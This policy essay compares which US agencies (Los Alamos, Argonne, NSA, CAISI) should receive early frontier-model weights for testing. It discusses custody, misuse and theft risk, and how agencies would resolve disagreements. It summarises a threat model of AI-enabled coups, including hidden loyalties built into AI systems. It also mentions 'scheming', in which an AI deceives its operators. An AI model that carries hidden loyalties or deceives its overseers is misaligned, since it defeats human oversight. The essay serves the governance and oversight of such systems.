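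The proposed assessors are federally funded research and development centres. Nearly all of DOE's national laboratories are too, but they are a worse fit for this role because, through the Genesis Mission, they accept models and computing credits from the companies whose products they would assess. The Pentagon's centres avoid that conflict, but they would be checking the work of the Pentagon, their own customer.

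Secrecy is another drawback of giving the models to security agencies. Analysts thought these agencies would be unlikely to share results with the public and other researchers, as CAISI could, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, before NSA had taken over, White House officials had already told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

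### The case for several recipients

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from a different danger, an AI-enabled coup. Forethought, which published their report, says the people most likely to carry one out are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. Advanced AI could make a coup easier in three ways. It could give a small group abilities that no one else has. AI workers could be loyal only to the people in charge, so a leader would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers or officials. Someone could also build hidden loyalties into an AI system.

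Giving several bodies access mainly addresses the danger that only one group has a model's abilities. If NSA, a laboratory and a congressional office all had the model, officials in one could not assume the others were defenceless. Detecting hidden loyalties requires an audit of the model, which a laboratory with the weights could help with. Preventing an AI workforce from obeying only one leader requires rules on how each recipient uses its copy. Besides shared access, Forethought therefore recommends audits, principles for government use, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

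The argument is theoretical, because no one has carried out such a coup and the report concerns systems that outperform top human experts in the relevant skills. It is still useful for comparing agencies because it focuses on what each agency could do with a model and who would give the orders.

### Testing the case for civilian laboratories

The case for giving frontier models to civilian laboratories rests on four premises: the laboratories have the scientific skill to understand a model; they have no armed forces, surveillance programmes or powers of arrest with which to abuse it; their work is more open to outside review than a security agency's; and the public shares in the benefits of their research. If all four are true, a laboratory can learn a lot from early access to a model and is less likely than NSA or the Pentagon to use it against anyone.

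On nuclear weapons, the laboratories' best claim is their expertise, as NNSA's help with Claude's nuclear classifier illustrates. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would go well beyond this expertise. Senator Hawley's office says in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that the programme would track risks to civil liberties and workers as well as to national security. A plutonium chemist at Los Alamos has no special knowledge of whether a model will damage the labour market. The bill also covers "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people who run it. CAISI has a specialist in such problems, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend.

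Argonne's lack of coercive power only partly distinguishes it from NSA, which has no general power to arrest people either. Unlike Argonne, NSA has programmes to intercept communications and break into networks, and a model that is good at hacking would strengthen those abilities. But the model could also supply much of the skill that a small group of scientists at Argonne lacked, so the absence of a hacking unit there is weaker protection than it would have been ten years ago.

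This premise is much weaker for Los Alamos. Civilians employ and supervise its scientists, but most of their work has a military purpose. Although the laboratory commands no troops, it designs weapons for the military, and weapons development is one of the abilities that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear a small group could monopolise. DOE also has its own intelligence office.

How much a laboratory can disclose depends on the model as well as the institution. Argonne can publish its research on fusion or batteries, but a developer supplying an unreleased model would probably insist on secrecy, and publishing the results might help attackers. Civilian status does not guarantee openness either, since CAISI is a civilian body and officials instructed it to stay silent. Even so, a science laboratory has outside researchers and university managers and regularly publishes its work, so a long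 silence there would be more noticeable than at NSA. The public would probably learn little about a test at Los Alamos that involved weapons secrets.

The laboratories' research and a security agency's defensive work can both benefit the public. The June order also told the Treasury, NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. A hospital whose network survives an attack because of that work gains as much as it would from a laboratory's discovery. However, NSA, unlike a science laboratory, might want to keep a flaw secret to use it for spying.

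Opponents can also argue that a civilian host offers no protection from the President, who commands DOE as well as the Pentagon. NNSA responded to the order against Claude within one working day, which supports this argument. The choice of agency can still matter when the President is not involved in the decision, which will be most of the time. An NSA director who wants to use a laboratory's model for an offensive operation has to persuade the Secretary of Energy or go to the White House, which gives more people a chance to object.

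A laboratory also has little power to act on what it discovers. A physicist who finds that a model can help build a weapon cannot delay the model's release. The Commerce Department can use export controls, as it did in June, and the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from its contracts. Under a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A laboratory would have to persuade one of these departments to act.

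DOE has its own conflict of interest because it promotes AI through the Genesis Mission. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power and in 1974 gave licensing to a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Representative Ro Khanna has called for a new AI regulator modelled on those for nuclear energy and aircraft. A new agency would avoid DOE's conflict but would need years to hire specialists like those the laboratories already have.

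### One model at four agencies

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is unusually good at hacking and weapons physics, and plans to release it in two months. It gives the weights to Los Alamos, Argonne, NSA and CAISI on the same day. Each runs the model on a computer it controls, though CAISI might have to borrow one. No developer is known to have done this, but the institutions are easier to compare if each has the same control over the model. The table assumes the laws and policies in force in December 2026.

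| | Los Alamos | Argonne | NSA | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Cleared staff who need it, possibly at all three weapons laboratories | Staff and approved visitors, with export rules limiting foreigners' access to the weights | NSA staff, both network defenders and hackers | Its own testers and invited experts from other agencies |
| Who can order its use | NNSA, the Secretary of Energy, the President | The Office of Science, the Secretary of Energy, the President | NSA's director, the Secretary of Defense, the President | The center's head, the Secretary of Commerce, the President |
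| Who would probably learn of misuse | Laboratory security staff, NNSA's field office and DOE's inspector general | Colleagues, managers, DOE's site office and its inspector general | NSA's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees | Colleagues, NIST and Commerce's inspector general |
| Who could act against the developer | DOE could end its contracts, but would need another department to restrict the model | The same as for Los Alamos | NSA can designate the model as covered; the Pentagon can exclude the supplier | Commerce can restrict foreign access through export controls |

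In the second week, testers discover that the model can break into software that controls electricity substations. At NSA, they can compare the attack with methods that foreign hackers already use and warn CISA and the power companies. The director can designate the model as covered, but this does not stop the developer from releasing it. NSA may also be tempted to save the method for use against another country's grid.

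CAISI would report the same discovery to the developer under their testing agreement and probably to the Commerce Secretary. If the developer will not delay the release, the Secretary can impose a licence requirement like the one that took two Anthropic models offline in June. CAISI would still have to compete with officials and business leaders who had more influence with the President.

Argonne's computer scientists might find the flaw while testing the model on open-source code. They could reproduce it and tell DOE, which is responsible for the security of the energy supply. Outside researchers could help, but a leak would become more likely as more people knew about the unrepaired flaw. DOE would then ask CISA to organise the repair and Commerce to deal with the developer.

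Los Alamos might miss this flaw, because its isolated machine cannot reach ordinary networks and its staff would be focused on weapons. But it would be by far the best of the four at noticing if the model suggested a workable shortcut in a bomb design. The laboratory could report that finding up through NNSA, and its employees could lawfully tell Congress.

The agencies rank differently on the risk of misuse. A senior official might privately ask for help reading an opponent's e-mail. NSA has the people, tools and network access to do it, and its staff might mistake the request for everyday work. The law restricts spying on Americans, but those who enforce it would first have to discover the secret operation. The request would be far outside normal work at CAISI or Argonne, so more of the staff would recognise it as improper. Los Alamos staff would also have to carry an attack program off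 the isolated network, which would give security officers a chance to notice. An employee's right to report technical findings might not cover an improper order, so she might have to rely on other whistleblower protections.

### How the answer changes with the purpose

The agency that leads testing should depend on the danger being studied. Los Alamos or Livermore should lead on nuclear weapons and NSA on advanced hacking, while CAISI can work with developers and study how models behave. This is close to the division in Biden's 2024 memorandum. Trump's June order covers only hacking, so the ATOMIC Act would fill a gap without taking work from NSA.

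Argonne or another science laboratory is the best recipient for public work, but it can usually wait for the public version. Waiting avoids giving more people access to secret weights.

None of the four is a convincing check on the developer by itself. A check needs access to the company's internal models, freedom to report, and some way to make the company respond. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would provide for access and for reports to Congress, but not for any power to act on a bad result. Gottheimer's bill would give NSA that power, but only when a company wanted to release or substantially change a model, and with less public reporting. Reuters reported that negotiators in the Senate talks considered letting federal courts decide disputes when the government wanted to block a model. A court could protect a company from an official's arbitrary decision, but it would depend on technical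 evidence from the agencies.

### Divided custody and its costs

One response is to divide custody so that no single agency controls the model. The simplest version gives each recipient a complete copy. If one agency misuses the model or hides its findings, another can repeat the tests. This helps only if the recipients are somewhat independent of one another, so adding an office that answers to Congress would help more than adding a fourth executive agency.

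Each additional copy of a model's weights makes theft more likely. If each host had a 2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a year, and the risks were independent, four hosts would have nearly an 8 per cent chance of at least one theft. The 2 per cent figure is illustrative, because the real one cannot be estimated from the public record of past leaks.

A second version keeps the weights on one isolated machine and lets several agencies query the model there. A weapons laboratory could guard the machine while CAISI, NSA and a congressional office ran separate tests. This would avoid extra copies and give each user the same model. The host could still exclude the others or monitor their queries, so the agreement would have to guarantee their access and protect their test records from the host.

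Custodians could also encrypt the weights and require keys from two agencies to run the model, so that neither agency could start it alone. An administrator could still copy the weights after both had approved a session, because the computer has to decrypt them to use them. Requiring two keys would also slow the response to an emergency. An agency trying to repair a power network at night could not wait for an official elsewhere to approve a session, so the system would need an emergency exception, which officials could abuse.

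Installing a copy takes time as well. About three to four months after the weights arrived, Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on its classified network, whereas the June order provides for up to 30 days of access. Unless the laboratory already had the machine and approvals ready, the developer could release the model before the tests began. If four agencies each took 30 days, one after another, the developer would wait 120 days. Working at the same time would shorten the wait to 30 days but require four copies or careful scheduling on a shared machine.

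Someone also has to decide what happens when the agencies disagree. If any one of four agencies could delay a release, and each independently and wrongly objected to 5 per cent of safe models, about 19 per cent of safe models would be delayed. Requiring two objections would cut that to about 1.4 per cent. But an objection from Los Alamos about a bomb design might be correct even if no other agency had the knowledge to support it. A better rule would let the specialist agency impose a short delay in its own field, then require a second body or a court to approve any extension.
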